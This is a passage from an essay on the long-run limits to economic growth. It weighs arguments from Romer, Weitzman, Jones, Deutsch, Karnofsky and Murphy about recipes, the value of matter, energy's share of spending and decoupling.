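The strongest reply to these calculations is that people value how matter is arranged, not how much of it there is. In Econlib's *Compound Rates of Growth*, Romer compares production to cooking. People who only cooked more of the same dishes would run out of ingredients, but growth comes mostly from better recipes. His example is coffee shops, which used to stock a separate lid for each size of cup until someone redesigned the cups so that one lid fits them all, which saves time and simplifies stocking. Abbot and Malani's example is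 a new pill that prevents disability or dementia in old age and takes hardly any extra energy to make.

Romer also argues that people underestimate how many recipes remain to be found. He considers mixtures of four chemical elements, chosen from about 100, in whole-number proportions from 1 to 10 with the smallest always 1. He counts about 330 billion of them, which would take laboratories nearly a million years to test at 1,000 a day. (He counts each mixture 24 times, once for every order of its elements. Without the repeats, testing would take about 37,000 years.) Chemists can go beyond these simple mixtures by varying temperature and pressure, or by building ordered structures such as proteins. As an existing example, Romer describes a cow as a small, mobile refinery that finds its own raw materials and makes copies of itself.

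Weitzman (1998), in *Recombinant Growth*, built a growth model in which new ideas come from combining old ones, as plant breeders cross existing varieties. Breeders can make 4,950 different crosses from 100 varieties and 19,900 from 200. If one cross in 100 is useful and a research station can test 200 crosses a year, it will find about two good varieties a year, however many crosses remain untested. Weitzman concluded that growth is ultimately limited by people's capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones, rather than by a shortage of ideas.

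Most combinations are probably useless. When Romer presented these calculations at a seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the combinations weren't "like chicken ice cream". In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) therefore asks how good the best recipe is likely to be. He treats the quality of each recipe as a random draw and assumes that people use only the best one they have found.

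If a recipe can include or omit each ingredient, N ingredients make 2^N recipes. In one of Jones's cases, the chance that a recipe's quality exceeds x falls exponentially as x rises. The quality of the best recipe then grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recipes, and therefore to N. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 raises the number of recipes from about a million to about a trillion, but makes the best one only about twice as good. If quality follows a bell curve instead, the best recipe improves only with the square root of N, so doubling the number of ingredients makes it about 41% better.

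Exponential growth therefore requires researchers to evaluate exponentially more ingredients, and in Jones's model this happens because the number of researchers grows exponentially. If a constant research staff adds the same number of ingredients each year, the best recipe keeps improving, but at a falling percentage rate. Jones finds some support in patent records for combination as a source of growth. The share of American patents based on a new combination of existing technologies rose from half in the 1800s to more than three-quarters in recent decades.

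The number of recipes can't prove that value has no ceiling. Jones's mathematics also applies if the quality of recipes has a maximum, in which case trying more combinations only brings the best recipe closer to that maximum.

The physicist David Deutsch argues more generally in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people with the right knowledge can achieve anything the laws of physics don't forbid, and that knowledge can grow without bound. People could solve a copper shortage, for example, by learning how to replace copper. But the limits set by waste heat and the speed of light would remain, because they follow from the laws of physics.

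### Value per atom

Karnofsky answered the argument from value in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*. He grants that one person could in theory have an experience that people valued at 10^71 times the output of today's economy. The economy would then be large enough without using more matter. To show how strange this would be, he imagines a second of someone's life worth as much as a year of today's world output, and then a whole year of such seconds. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having that year, the total would be about 3 × 10^77 times today's output. Growth of 2% a year would get there in about 9,000 years, and 1,200 years later the economy would have to be some 20 billion times more valuable still. (Karnofsky's own total is ten times higher, because he counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but this adds less than 150 years.)

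He concludes that such growth is possible in theory, but that nobody has good reason to expect a trend only a few centuries old to continue for so long. That conclusion is fair if, as he assumes, 2% growth means that people get 2% more of what they value each year.

Official statistics measure growth slightly differently from Karnofsky. Statisticians compare each year's output with the previous year's and multiply the ratios. After 8,200 years, the product might be 10^70 even if no person would value the final economy at 10^70 times the first, because tastes and goods would have changed completely. So measured growth could continue for longer than growth in Karnofsky's sense, but it would mean less.

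### Whether energy would become almost free

Murphy has a different objection. Suppose that energy, food and materials stop growing when they make up half the economy, while the whole economy keeps growing by 2.3% a year. Their share would fall to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. He thinks it absurd that people would spend almost nothing on things they can't live without. One rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. He expects prices to settle at a level that stops their share from falling further, which would end growth.

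This argument leaves out the effect of rising prices on shares of spending. Suppose the supply of food and energy is constant, while the output of films, software and medical advice grows by 4.6% a year. If people always spend half their income on each group, food and energy become steadily more expensive relative to the rest. Statisticians weight the growth of each group by its share of spending, so total output grows by 2.3% a year. It can keep growing at this rate even though the share spent on food and energy never falls.

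Growth dies out if goods like food and energy are complements to goods like films, software and advice, as cloth and teaching are in Baumol's example. As films, software and advice become more plentiful, their share of spending shrinks, so their growth adds less and less to total output. In this case Murphy is right that growth stops, but food and energy take up nearly all spending instead of becoming almost free.

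The outcome therefore depends on how readily people accept other things in place of physical goods. History provides no direct test, because nobody has observed a long period in which the supply of food and energy stayed constant while everything else grew. In rich countries, food has fallen from around half of household spending to around a tenth, but farmers were also producing more food per person during that time.

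### Decoupling so far

Economists call it relative decoupling when resource use grows more slowly than output, and absolute decoupling when resource use falls while output grows. The world has relative decoupling for energy. Murphy finds that energy use per dollar of output has fallen by 1.1% a year, close to the 1.20% yearly gain in output per unit of energy in Abbot and Malani's data. According to the International Energy Agency, world energy demand grew by 2.2% in 2024, while output grew by about 3.2%.

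Some rich countries, including Britain, use less energy than they did in 2000 although their economies have grown. But a country can also reduce its energy use by importing goods it once made, and moving production abroad does not reduce waste heat worldwide. According to a study of Switzerland that Murphy cites, such imports accounted for much of the country's apparent decoupling of economic growth from energy use.

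Abbot and Malani also examined energy and 17 other resources, mostly from about 1960 to the late 2010s. Output per unit of resource rose for all but aluminium and lithium. Yet the world's total use of all 18 increased, at rates from 0.07% a year for land to 5.5% for lithium.

The two authors take the differences between these rates as evidence that industry can move away from scarce resources. For example, land use fell by 1.8% a year relative to energy use, while aluminium use rose by 2.3% a year relative to energy use. This is good evidence against the claim that a shortage of any one metal would stop growth. It is less informative about waste heat, because making aluminium also takes energy.

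More efficient machines can't keep reducing energy use per dollar of output forever. Murphy notes that electric motors are already 80 to 90% efficient, and that the best lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. If lamps improved by 1.1% a year, they would reach that limit within about 100 years. Abbot and Malani reply that he makes a category error by applying physical arguments to output, which is not a physical quantity. They are right that a limit on lamp efficiency does not limit the value of what people do with the light. But further gains in output per unit of energy would then have to come increasingly from changes in what people buy, and past improvements in engines and lamps are poor evidence of how long such gains could continue.

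### Growth that slows but never ends

Those who say growth must end and those who say it never will may both be right, if they mean different things by growth. Murphy, Karnofsky and Hanson's calculations concern growth at a constant percentage rate. Suppose instead that the economy adds the same amount every year, equal to 2% of today's output. After 8,200 years it will be 165 times as large as today, compared with 3 × 10^70 times under exponential growth of 2% a year. By then it will be growing by only about 0.01% a year, but under this assumption its size has no upper limit.

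Several of the processes in the dispute have this form. The volume that ships travelling at light speed can reach grows as the cube of time, at least for a while. Weitzman's research station finds a constant number of new varieties each year, and in Jones's exponential case a research staff of constant size keeps improving the best recipe. Growth in these cases slows without ever stopping, as it does in Jones's earlier model with a constant population.

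Value may not be able to increase without limit. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein argued in 1981 that a region of finite size and energy can hold only a finite amount of information. If so, a finite stock of matter has finitely many distinguishable arrangements. If value depends only on how matter is arranged at a given time, it can't exceed the value of the best arrangement. That limit could be so high that nobody would ever come near it.

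To escape this argument, people would need ever more resources, or would have to value the whole history of what they learn and experience rather than any single arrangement. Deutsch suggests that knowledge might continue to grow even in a universe whose expansion accelerates. Depending on what drives the acceleration, people might be able to use it as a source of energy. They would have to collect the energy over ever greater distances, so their thinking would become slower and slower, but it would never have to stop.
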